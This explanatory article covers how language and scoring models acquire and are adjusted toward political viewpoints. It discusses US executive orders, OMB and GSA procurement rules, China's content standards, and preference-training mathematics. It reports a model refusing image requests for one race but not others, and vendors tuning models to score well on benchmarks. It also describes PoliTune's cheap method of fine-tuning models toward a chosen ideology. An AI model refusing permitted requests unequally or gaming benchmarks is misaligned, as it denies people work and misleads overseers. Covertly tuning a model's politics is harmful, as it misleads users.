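# How machine-learning models are adjusted to reflect political viewpoints, and how that differs from questions about training data

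## Three separate questions about a model: its data, its adjustment and its use

A machine-learning model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Two kinds matter in disputes about politics and fairness. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text. Scoring models produce a number about a person, such as the chance that a borrower will default or that a patient will need extra care. Banks, employers, courts and welfare offices use these numbers to make decisions about people, and some public agencies have begun to use language models for similar work.

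Critics charge that developers tune both kinds of model toward a particular worldview in the name of fairness, and a 2025 US executive order on "woke AI" turned that charge into federal policy. Defenders answer that the tuning corrects faults the models pick up from their data. Much of this argument mixes three questions that need different evidence: where the training data came from, what someone did to the model afterwards, and whether the model is fit for the decision at hand. Someone can know a great deal about one of these and almost nothing about the others, because of how people build the models and who makes the decisions at each stage.

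### How developers make a language model

A language model begins as a very large set of random numbers, called parameters. In pre-training, the developer's computers process an enormous collection of text and repeatedly change the parameters so that the model gets slightly better at predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Pre-training is most of the work. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of building a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The team pre-trained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. For the larger model, training the base model took about 47 days, compared with about nine for all later stages.

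At this stage, the developer chooses which text to include and in what proportions. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which describes its six open models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), chose its mixture of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific writing by predicting how well a full-size model trained on each mixture would score on benchmarks. On that account, the political make-up of the text was a by-product that the team selected neither for nor against.

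Pre-training produces a base model. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes such a model as completing text without following instructions. Given a question, it may continue with more questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant, and usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example requests paired with the answers the developer wants. Whoever writes those answers, or the guidelines for them, makes choices that can be political, such as whether the assistant should respond to a question about abortion law by taking a side, setting out the arguments or declining to answer.

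In preference training, which comes next, raters compare answers and mark the better one. The raters may be people or other AI models, and *From Tokens To Agents* adds that upvotes on a site like Reddit can also be used. In the classic method, these judgments train a reward model, which scores new answers, and the scores guide further training. A newer method, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses the comparisons to change the model's parameters directly, without a reward model. The developer picks and instructs the raters, but they also use their own judgment in thousands of comparisons. Some post-training involves hardly any opinion. For example, the K2 Team trained separate versions of its largest model on search, tool use and other tasks, with a verifier scoring the outcome, and then merged them.

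Two more steps leave the parameters unchanged. The operator, the company or agency using the model, can write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the user's message. The operator or the developer can also add filters, separate programs that block or alter a request or an answer. These steps can have significant effects. *Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT 5.2 on questions of Colorado unemployment law, some with decisive facts left out. Under a short, general prompt, the model identified 30% of the incomplete cases as undecidable. Under fuller instructions, the same model identified 90%, but its accuracy on the complete cases fell from 85% to 68%.

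### How organisations make a scoring model

A scoring model is usually far smaller, and its developers make their most consequential choice before training it. Suppose a hospital wants to find the patients with the greatest need for care. Databases don't record need directly, so a data scientist picks something they do record, perhaps the cost of each patient's past treatment, and trains the model to predict that. This recorded quantity is called the target variable. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed fifteen data scientists in health care and education about how they choose one. Besides validity, they wanted a target that was simple, predictable and portable to other settings, and that required few resources. When a target proved hard to predict, they sometimes swapped it for another.

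That choice can unintentionally disadvantage a group. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of poorer people who live far from the city centre and travel further to work. If an employer defines a good employee as one who is seldom late, that definition puts them at a disadvantage even if the model predicts lateness accurately. Checking the model against the chosen target will not reveal this problem, and *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) warns that such checks depend heavily on which stand-in the evaluator picks.

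After the target is chosen, the organisation decides which years, people and facts to include in the training records. Each record is a past case, with some facts about the person and the outcome. Training fits a formula to those records, and the formula gives each new person a score. Developers may also impose a fairness constraint, which requires scores or errors to satisfy a stated relation between groups. Finally, managers set the score above which a person is sent to an investigator. Lowering this threshold sends more people to an investigator without changing the model.

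Amsterdam piloted a welfare-fraud model called Smart Check. According to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, the model used addresses, family composition, income, assets and earlier welfare claims to give each application a risk score, and it flagged those with high scores for investigation. Lighthouse Reports, which examined the code and data, says it was designed to replicate the first screening that city staff did by hand. The *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register lists the model as out of use, with an end date of September 2023.

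### Provenance, adjustment and suitability

With the steps laid out, each question attaches to different people and different evidence.

| Question | What it asks | Facts that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Where did the training data come from, on what terms did the developer obtain it, and what did the developer do to it? | Source lists, licences, collection dates, filtering rules |
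| Adjustment | Who deliberately changed the model's behaviour after pre-training, how, and with what effect? | Example answers, rater guidelines, system prompts, filters, fairness constraints; the same tests run before and after each change |
| Suitability | Is this model valid, accurate and accountable enough for this decision about these people? | Results on real cases of the same kind, error rates by group, the rules for human review and appeal |

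The answers to the three questions can differ widely. In an invented example, a benefits agency has more appeals than its referees can hear and wants a language model to sort them into those likely to succeed, those likely to fail and those that lack the facts for a decision.

One supplier offers a model trained entirely on licensed texts and has published the list of them. Testers have also run a paired-prompt test, in which they made the same request for two opposing political sides and compared the answers, and they found no difference. The agency then tries the model on old files. In one, an employer alleges misconduct but never describes it, and the model wrongly puts the appeal in the "likely to fail" pile. It does the same with dozens of similar appeals, so it is unsuitable for this job even though its training texts are licensed and it is politically even-handed.

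That fault occurs in real systems. Afane and colleagues wrote 250 questions on Colorado unemployment insurance and gave four AI systems the statutes and the state's own guidance for adjudicators. The systems were right on 84% to 90% of the complete cases and, on average, on 15% of the incomplete ones. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 declared the claimant ineligible in 94 of 139 incomplete cases, though none of the files contained a disqualifying fact. Newer models have since replaced these and may do better, but a further result should remain relevant. When the researchers made Sonnet 4.5 list the required facts, check each against the file and review its own check before ruling, its accuracy on incomplete cases rose from 8% to 89%. Its training data and parameters had not changed, so a model's suitability depends partly on the procedure around it.

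Now take a second supplier, which scraped its text from the web and kept no usable record. Ask its model about tax policy and it leans consistently to one side. But on two thousand past appeals, with experienced referees checking, it sorts nearly all of them correctly and sets the incomplete ones aside. The agency has good evidence on accuracy and next to none on provenance. A publisher may still have a claim over copied books, and a taxpayer may reasonably dislike paying for a slanted product. Neither complaint shows that the appeals are badly sorted. (Nor does accuracy complete the case for suitability, since claimants must also be able to learn the reasons for a ruling and contest it.)

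The questions are connected. If those two thousand appeals were in the scraped text, the model may be repeating rulings it has already seen, and without a record of the data nobody can rule that out. The agency would have to test on new appeals. A slant on tax might also affect how the model weighs a worker's account against an employer's, and testing it on appeals would show whether it does.

Nevada has an agency similar to the invented one. Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) describes a process in which the state transcribes the appeal hearing, a Google system compares the transcript with relevant cases and law and recommends a decision, and a referee checks that decision. TechRadar's *Nevada plans to use Google AI to expedite unemployment benefits appeals* reports that the state trained no model of its own. Questions about the training data therefore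 go to Google, while the state is responsible for gathering evidence on suitability. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reports that the contract requires nine in ten rulings to be correct in the judgment of state workers. It also reports that in trials on old appeals the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law or missed documents, faults the agency's director says it has fixed. A paired-prompt test on politicians would not have detected either fault.

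### Adjustment uses data too

Adjusting a model after its initial training also involves data, so the use of data does not distinguish the two stages. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, describes post-training as showing the model "specific types of additional data". Example answers and records of preference judgments both have sources, licences and a political make-up.

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, measured the political make-up of training data by using AI classifiers to label samples of documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. In the pre-training and mid-training collections they examined, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.66 and 2.55 to one. The ratio was 6.28 in the supervised fine-tuning set for Olmo 3 and 4.46 in its preference set. However,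 only 2.6% of the sampled fine-tuning documents leaned either way. The classifiers also missed left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger. These ratios do not show whether anyone intended the imbalance or how it affected the model, but a provenance record that stops at pre-training would leave out the most lopsided sets.

Data typical of post-training also appears in earlier stages. Many developers now add mid-training between pre-training and post-training, and Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data in theirs to prepare the model for post-training. The survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) finds the same practice in the Yi-Lightning model. The K2 Team included data in the style of supervised fine-tuning in pre-training itself, along with roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text. If a post-trained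 model wrote such text, a base model trained on it could plausibly pick up some of the habits that post-training had instilled.

Researchers can compare a base model with its finished version to see what post-training did, but the comparison is less reliable if the base model has already been trained on instruction-style data. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven such pairs and found one "base" model that behaved unlike the other six. They suspected that it had already absorbed instruction-style data, but could not tell from the public release. Whether a set of text counts as data or adjustment therefore depends on when the developer used it and what the developer wanted it to do.

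### Three meanings of "bias"

The word "bias" causes at least as much confusion. In statistics it means error that consistently goes in one direction. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published by the US standards agency NIST, contrasts this with random error, which balances out on average. It also gives the meaning in US discrimination law, which concerns how a decision treats or affects people with a protected characteristic such as race or sex. In disputes about chatbots, the word often also means political slant, a consistent difference in how a model treats opposing positions, parties or countries.

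The benefits agency could have any one of these problems without the others. A model that rejects too many valid appeals from everybody has a statistical bias. A model that is accurate overall but wrongly rejects claimants with limited English twice as often as others treats groups unequally. And a model might sort every appeal correctly but, when asked for speeches on benefit levels, write a warm one for the legislator who would raise them and a grudging one for the legislator who would cut them.

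Whether a bias is a fault depends on the standard used to judge it. Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, point out that unequal treatment is sometimes right, since there is no reason for a financial questionnaire to ask US citizens about green cards. They recommend naming the standard that a system violates and explaining why the violation is good or bad in that setting. Descriptions of political slant should also name a standard, because a model can be balanced between two parties and still be far from the average voter's views. Ceron and colleagues write of "stances" instead of "bias" because they think readers take "bias" to mean something that needs correcting.

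*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) objects that defining bias as distance from the truth leaves out the social conditions behind the records. If past officials turned down one group too readily, a model can match their decisions perfectly and continue the practice. Changing the model to prevent this reduces unequal treatment but adds error when measured against the old records. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), a philosophical paper, describes AI researchers and social scholars talking past one another over algorithmic bias. A developer who announces less bias may mean that two groups' error rates have moved closer together, while a critic may take this to mean that somebody has edited the model's politics.

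## The charge that fairness work builds in a worldview, and the rules it has produced

The charge that fairness work builds a worldview into AI became official US policy in July 2025 with the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14319*, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". In the order, Trump argues that Americans of all ages will learn from AI, so ideology built into a model can distort what they learn. He singles out "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), which he says "displaces the commitment to truth in favor of preferred outcomes", and gives three examples without naming the models. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American founders in images. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but agreed to do so for people of other races. A third told a user not to "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

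The order lets developers build in a political judgment that the user asked for or can readily see, so it mainly targets judgments that users cannot see. That concern is a stronger argument than the order's examples. Employees at the few companies that make the chatbots most people use decide which answers count as biased or harmful, write those decisions into guidelines and training examples, and call the result fairness or safety. A reader who distrusts a newspaper can find out who edits it and buy another, but a chatbot's user gets a fluent answer with no sign of the rules behind it and may take a contested opinion for a neutral fact.

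### Four claims and the evidence each needs

The charge combines four claims: models have a political slant, developers put it there on purpose, they did so through fairness and bias work, and the models became less truthful as a result. Proving any one of these would leave the others unproven.

Showing that a model's behaviour is slanted takes many paired prompts, with varied wording and a standard of balance chosen in advance. A single screenshot shows only that a model once gave a bad answer. The order's example of the refused images is the right kind of test because it compares the same request for different groups, but it is only one comparison.

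The best evidence of intent is what people wrote down, such as guidelines for raters, system prompts and internal messages. Testing a model before and after post-training can show that the training caused a slant, but not that anyone intended it. For instance, it's quite possible that nobody chose the imbalance that Ceron and colleagues found in fine-tuning data.

To show that fairness work causes a model's political slant, a developer would need to compare two versions of the model, identical except that one was trained without the examples and instructions meant to reduce bias. If both lean the same way, the slant came from somewhere else, perhaps the web text or the raters' own preferences. Outsiders can rarely run this experiment on a commercial model.

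Loss of truthfulness is easiest to test on questions with known answers, because researchers can count errors before and after an adjustment. Many political questions have no such answer. Of the order's three examples, only the historical images are plainly a matter of fact. The refusal was unequal treatment, and the reply about the apocalypse was a moral judgment, which may be absurd but is not a factual error. The images are the critics' strongest example, since Google itself traced the errors in its Gemini model to tuning meant to show a range of people.

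Trump's definition of DEI makes the charge harder to assess because it covers very different things. It includes distorting facts about race or sex, which few people would defend. It also includes the "incorporation of concepts like" critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism. A model that can explain what psychologists mean by unconscious bias, and why some of them doubt the evidence for it, has in one sense incorporated the concept. Finally, the definition includes discrimination on the basis of race or sex, which much fairness work tries to detect and prevent.

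### What defenders of fairness work reply

One common reply is that leaving a model alone is also a choice. Hickok (2026) argues in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that bias is inherent in the data and design of all AI systems, and that models amplify the most common views in their data. A developer who adjusts nothing therefore passes on the slant of the available text. This is a good answer to critics who treat the unadjusted model as neutral, but it doesn't show that any particular adjustment is an improvement. A critic can also accept the argument and still want developers to publish what they chose.

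Defenders also point out that much bias work corrects errors. An engineer who finds out why a benefits model wrongly rejects claimants with limited English more often than others, and fixes the cause, makes the model both fairer and more accurate. This is a strong defense of corrections like that one, but not of outputs like a female pope, where the adjustment created the error. The hard cases lie in between, where old records reflect unjust decisions and the two sides disagree about whether to treat those records as the truth.

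The objection to the order itself is that it takes a side, because it forbids manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" and names no other dogma. Supporters can answer that an example doesn't narrow a general rule, and that a model that promoted the opposite doctrine would break it too. How the order is enforced is a better test of bias than its wording. Hickok's organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, joined others in telling the White House that Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, violates the order. They cited its statements about a "white genocide" in South Africa and others questioning the Holocaust death toll. As of March 2026, Hickok writes, the administration had taken no action and was expanding Grok's use, including on a Defense Department platform that more than three million people can use. That looks one-sided, but Hickok gives no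 example of officials penalising a left-leaning model under the order either, so weak enforcement in general would explain the facts equally well.

### What Executive Order 14319 requires

The order limits which AI models the government can buy, and it does not restrict what companies sell to the public. The Trump administration states that the government should be hesitant to regulate private AI models but has a duty not to buy ones that sacrifice accuracy to ideology.

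Federal agencies may buy only language models developed according to two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", contains two tests. Models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", which is a test of their behaviour, whatever its cause. Developers must also not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into the outputs, which is a test of what they did and why. A model that absorbed a slant from web text without its developer noticing could therefore fail the first test but pass the second.

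The ban on encoded judgments has a wide exception for judgments that the user prompts or can readily see. A model may write a partisan speech on request. A developer could apparently also build in a political viewpoint openly, for instance by publishing a system prompt that tells the model to favour free markets, although such a model would hardly be a neutral tool. Trump told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and purchasing, to let vendors meet the transparency requirement by disclosing system prompts, specifications or evaluations. Where practicable, agencies are to avoid asking for the model's parameters. A vendor that breaks the terms gets a reasonable period to fix the problem. If the agency then ends the contract, the vendor pays for removing the model.

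The order covers language models and leaves it to OMB to say when agencies should apply the principles to other AI. Scoring models for loans, jobs or bail, the subject of a great deal of fairness research, are therefore outside its main rule. (A later order, Executive Order 14365, extended the charge to state laws such as Colorado's on algorithmic discrimination.)

### The documents that agencies must ask for

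Russell Vought, OMB's director, issued its instructions in December 2025 in memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The memorandum repeats the two principles but drops the words "such as DEI". It gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and it expires after two years unless OMB decides otherwise. It exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply it to them where practicable. Agencies also don't have to apply its terms to models they obtain under free, open-source licences.

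Vendors must supply a minimum set of documents for every purchase, and an agency can ask for more if its planned use requires it. Most of the items fit under data, adjustment or use, though Vought doesn't group them that way.

| Question | Minimum documents | Further items an agency may request |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A data card, if the vendor offers one; often a summary of the training process | Pre-training steps that affect factual accuracy; any training or development abroad, and in which country |
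| Adjustment | Often a list of risks and what the developer did about them | Post-training steps that affect factual accuracy; system prompts; filters; attempts to provoke biased answers; changes made to satisfy a foreign government's rules; results of bias tests; changes by a reseller |
| Use | Acceptable use policy; tutorials and guides; a channel for complaints | Scores on ambiguous and on straightforward questions; tools for comparing models; features that make a model cite its sources |

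The rules focus most on adjustment and least on data, which fits a policy aimed at what developers do to their models. The bias tests can include paired-prompt tests on political topics. The minimum tier covers "model, system, and/or data cards", and Vought notes that vendors seldom produce all three. Hickok objects that agencies need not ask where the data came from, although training-data disclosure laws elsewhere require that information. An agency could therefore receive every document on the minimum list and still be unable to tell whether a slant began in the training text.

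Hickok's other complaint is that vendors report their own benchmark scores. Companies can tune a model to do well on a popular benchmark without making it better at anything else. Hickok also points out that existing contracts need changing only "to the extent practicable", although most of the large developers already had contracts. The further criticism that complaints go to the vendor and not to the government is only partly right, because Vought also requires agencies to give their own staff a way to report violations.

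Vought concedes in a footnote that truth-seeking "will likely be more relevant" than ideological neutrality for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents. Another note suggests that public-facing models may need more documentation. The same reasoning applies to a model that sorts unemployment appeals. The systems that Afane and colleagues tested failed at truth-seeking when they ruled on incomplete cases, and scores on ambiguous questions might reveal that fault.

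The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, calls the guidance relatively limited because it bans no particular model and only requires vendors to explain how they built, trained and modified their models. But Vought wants agencies to treat the relevant requirements as material to eligibility and payment, so a vendor who refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract.

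### How the GSA clause changed

An order to agencies affects a company only through its contracts with them. The General Services Administration (GSA) runs contracts that many other agencies buy through, and it spent much of 2026 rewriting a standard AI clause for those contracts.

The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to follow the two principles, and it named "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as an example of dogma. In some ways it went further than the order. It covered AI systems in general, which could include scoring models. It banned intentionally encoded ideological judgments, even those that a user requested or could see. It also forbade systems to refuse a government request because of the company's own policies, which would have overridden one common kind of adjustment. GSA could test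 a system at any time with its own benchmarks, which it could keep secret.

In June GSA published a new version. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) finds it narrower than the earlier draft almost everywhere except on bias. The new version applied only where a language model processed government data, and it dropped the rule against refusals and the mention of DEI. However, contractors now had to "ensure" compliance, with no allowance for commercial efforts. The draft also listed ways a contractor might introduce ideology, including fine-tuning, system prompts, retrieved documents and the selection of training data, so a rule about adjusting models now also covered where their data came from.

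The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents small software companies, objected that this would put virtually every language model in violation, since all developers must choose their training data. That reads too much into the draft, which prohibited using data selection to embed partisan judgments, not selection itself. The association makes a better point about proof. A small firm that builds on an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, can't audit why the original developer chose one text over another, so it can't certify that nobody had a political motive.

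Secret benchmarks also drew complaints. Under the June draft, a contractor might see the test only when the government was already ending the contract because of it. The Association for Competitive Technology accepted that publishing exact tests would encourage companies to train for them, but wanted at least a general description fixed when the parties sign. It argued that otherwise a change of administration or a disagreement with an official could change what counts as neutral, and cited the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic as a reason to worry.

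The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, argued that the draft contradicted itself because it required contractors to detect and reduce bias, yet its neutrality principle seemed to forbid them to filter outputs. Whether these duties conflict depends on what "bias" means. Reducing errors that affect one group need not involve a political judgment, but filtering answers about immigration probably would. The alliance also objected that "neutral" and "nonpartisan" are too vague for engineers to implement. This objection is harder to answer, because an engineer needs to know whether neutral means treating two parties alike, matching average opinion or declining to take sides.

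Other objections concerned responsibility and legal authority. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) explain in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that the June requirements applied throughout the supply chain, including to companies that might not be party to the main contract. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, which sells a platform that runs other companies' models, called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for models it doesn't control. Palantir also argued that GSA had no authority to make a governmentwide rule and urged the agency to withdraw the rule. A coalition of contractors told GSA that resellers and operators generally cannot "guarantee model neutrality". The point about control is sound, though all these companies have money at stake. A reseller can change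 a system prompt or add a filter, but usually has no say in pre-training.

GSA issued the current clause at the end of September as a "class deviation", which lets it take effect before formal rulemaking. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the clause no longer bans embedding "partisan or ideological judgments". Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a model that prioritises accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. The clause also caps what a contractor owes for removing a model at 25% of the value of the affected order.

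GSA kept the government's right to assess models for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content". The government may also suspend a model at any time, whereas the June draft had allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed the problem. The contractor promises to make reasonable efforts at accuracy, but the government can still stop using a model whose answers it dislikes.

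Reactions were mostly relieved. In *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026), the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman responds "Hallelujah" to the changes and takes them as a sign of how unworkable the neutrality requirement was. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but worries that officials could label any content they dislike "ideological". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the shorter clause still leaves some room for political pressure on vendors, but less than before.

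The clause took effect on 19 October, and the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* gives 6 November as the planned date for adding it to GSA's large schedule of standing contracts. The order remains in force despite GSA's retreat, and it still requires agencies to put compliance with both principles into their contracts. Contractors must still provide documents and testing methods related to the principles when the government asks.

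The Pentagon kept closer to the original wording. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that John Tenaglia, the Pentagon's head of contracting policy, told the military services on 20 October that compliance with the White House directives was mandatory. He supplied three templates: a form for choosing which documents to demand, wording that tells bidders what to submit, and terms for the contract. Buyers can adapt them to the risk of each purchase. A company may therefore face an explicit neutrality term when it sells a model to the Army but only the accuracy term when it sells the same model through GSA.

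### China's rules require political content

China regulates the politics of chatbots openly and on a much larger scale. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 4 requires these services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system, damages the country's image or undermines national unity. The same article requires providers to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, belief, sex and age, among other grounds, when they choose training data and when they design and improve a model. The same engineers must therefore meet both the political and the fairness requirements at these stages.

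TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024, sets numerical thresholds for these duties. Developers must reject a data source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful, a category that includes violations of core socialist values. They must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a model's sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions on one list. It may refuse no more than 5% on another, which covers subjects such as China's political system and history, so a developer can't pass by making the model refuse all political questions.

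Unlike the Chinese rules, the US order requires neutrality, allows political judgments that users can see, and applies only to what the government buys. Critics may be right that the phrase "such as DEI" takes a side, but the order does not require models to endorse a party or a system of government. However, Chinese developers can work towards published thresholds, while GSA's drafts would let the government withhold its benchmarks.

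If a developer retrains a model to pass China's tests and then offers it to a US agency, the developer may have to account for the change, because Vought lists modifications made to satisfy a foreign government among the items an agency may request. The Business Software Alliance opposed a similar duty in GSA's June draft. It argued that companies design global products to meet many countries' laws at once and often cannot say which law a given feature is meant to satisfy.

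## Changing a model's politics by further training on examples and preferences

A developer who wants a model to pass China's tests, or to satisfy a US agency, usually trains the finished model a little further rather than starting again from the original text, because this costs far less. A few hundred examples can be enough. Both supervised fine-tuning and preference training can change a model's politics a lot, and in recent experiments this has happened even when the examples were about music or office policy.

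### Training on example answers

In supervised fine-tuning, the training program calculates the probability the model assigns to each successive token of an example answer, then changes the parameters slightly to raise it. After enough repetitions, the model answers in the manner of the examples, even when a request resembles none of them.

Developers rely on this carry-over because they can't write an answer to every possible question. It also makes side effects hard to predict. Training a model on answers about tax policy may also change what the model writes about policing or schools, and developers can't tell how by reading the training examples.

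### How preference training magnifies a majority

In the standard mathematical treatment of preference training, every answer has a reward, a number for how good it is. The chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their rewards, through the logistic function:

P(rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(reward of A − reward of B)))

The chance is 50% when the gap is zero and approaches 100% as the gap grows. To train a reward model, the developer looks for the rewards that best fit the raters' choices.

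The next stage changes the language model so that its answers earn higher rewards, with a penalty for straying from the original model. A number called β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty. If the training fully succeeds, each answer ends up with

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

where ∝ means "proportional to", so that the new probabilities still add up to 100%. Direct preference optimization aims at the same result.

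Suppose a model answers a question about rent control favourably half the time and critically the other half. If 60% of raters prefer the favourable answer, the odds are 1.5 to 1, and the reward gap is ln 1.5, about 0.41. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the favourable answer by exp(ln 1.5 / 0.1) = 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. The model then gives the favourable answer about 98% of the time.

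| Raters who prefer the answer | How often the model gives it, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |

At β = 1 the model reproduces the raters' split. At lower values it magnifies the majority, and the minority's preferred answer nearly disappears.

The choice of raters can therefore strongly affect a model's political slant. Suppose 80% of one political camp prefer the favourable answer, but only 20% of another do. With equal numbers from each camp, the raters split evenly and the model doesn't change. If two-thirds come from the first camp, 60% of all raters prefer the favourable answer, and the model gives it 98% of the time. Even if only 55% come from the first camp, the model gives it 77% of the time. A developer who hires whoever is available could end up with a strongly slanted model even if every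 rater is honest and no guideline mentions politics.

This arithmetic simplifies real training. The formula gives each answer a single reward for all raters, so it treats disagreement between two camps as random noise around one level of quality. It also assumes that the reward model is accurate and that training runs to completion, whereas developers often stop early. A real model can also give far more than two answers, and if most raters prefer an even-handed answer to either partisan one, the same mathematics will favour the even-handed answer. Developers can encourage even-handed answers through their guidelines, and methods such as Political Consistency Training aim for even-handedness directly. The result also depends on the starting point. An answer that the model originally gave 10% of the time would rise to about 86%, not 98%.

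### Tuning a model left or right on purpose

Agiza, Mostagir and Reda showed in *PoliTune* (2024) that giving a model a chosen ideology can take little computing power. They drew on Truth Social, a platform with a conservative audience, for right-leaning material and on Democratic sections of Reddit for left-leaning material. They trained two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, on a single graphics processor. To reduce the computation needed, they used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones.

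The researchers tried both fine-tuning on examples and training on preferences. The fine-tuning sets held 9,000 right-leaning and 11,000 left-leaning examples, and the preference sets held 2,800 and 2,300. GPT-4 rated the models' answers to a handful of questions about parties, politicians and their own ideology. The researchers also gave the models the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social scale. The models moved in the intended direction on both measures. Training on raw text that was not arranged as requests and answers worked much less well.

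The preference training used β = 0.1, as in the rent-control example, but here the preferences were unanimous. A larger model had written one answer to fit the target ideology and one to oppose it, so the preferred answer always came from the same side. When preferences are unanimous, the best-fitting reward gap is infinite, so the formula has no finite solution and in practice the outcome depends on when the developer stops training.

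These results show that a developer can make a model profess an ideology, but not how the model would behave when someone asks it to summarize a news story. Two of the three researchers later studied the drawbacks of such tuning. *A Multi-Dimensional Audit of Politically Aligned Large Language Models* (Korver, Mostagir and Reda, 2026) compared versions of Llama and Mistral tuned on the *PoliTune* data with seven models given system prompts to act as a left-wing or right-wing person.

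Political tuning could weaken a model's reasoning. On multiple-choice questions about formal logic and logical fallacies, Mistral fell from 50.6% correct to 45.0% after left-wing tuning and to 26.6% after right-wing tuning, which is close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Llama fell from 61.1% to 51.2% after left-wing tuning but barely changed after right-wing tuning, scoring 60.9%. The researchers blame the quality of the data, but the two models trained on the same material and lost different amounts, so the damage also depends on the model.

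To test fairness, the researchers described 40 invented Americans, once as liberal and once as conservative, and had each model complete a sentence about them. They scored the difference in tone on a scale from −10 to 10. The difference was at most 1.25 points for the fine-tuned models, no more than for the most lopsided untuned model, but reached almost 3.4 points for the role-playing models. Telling a model to play a partisan seems to produce a caricature that disparages opponents, while training it on partisan arguments changed its positions with less hostility toward ordinary people. The fine-tuned models were less even-handed about famous politicians, and the left-tuned Llama wrote markedly angrier text about conservatives than about liberals.

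Korver and colleagues also tested truthfulness, using questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. Fine-tuned models generally lost more accuracy than role-playing ones, and right-tuned Mistral lost the most. Across the models, the further right one scored, the fewer politically sensitive questions it answered correctly, with correlations between −0.5 and −0.6. The experiment can't show that conservative views are less true, because the right-wing training data was based on social media posts that nobody had checked for accuracy, and a model told to act as a right-wing person may repeat a conspiracy theory because it is imitating someone who believes it. The researchers suggest that right-leaning tuning may reduce agreement with the norms built into such benchmarks.

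Finally, 192 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, read the models' arguments about abortion regulation, universal healthcare and a carbon tax. Models that wrote about politicians with more anger and toxicity tended to shift readers' opinions further (a correlation of 0.64), although readers did not rate their arguments as more persuasive. The study had no untuned model for comparison, so it can't show whether tuning made any model more persuasive.

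The audit supports one limited point in the charge against fairness work, that political tuning can make a model less truthful. But the tuning it examined was openly partisan, and none of the training data came from an attempt to reduce bias.

### Removing Chinese censorship from DeepSeek R1

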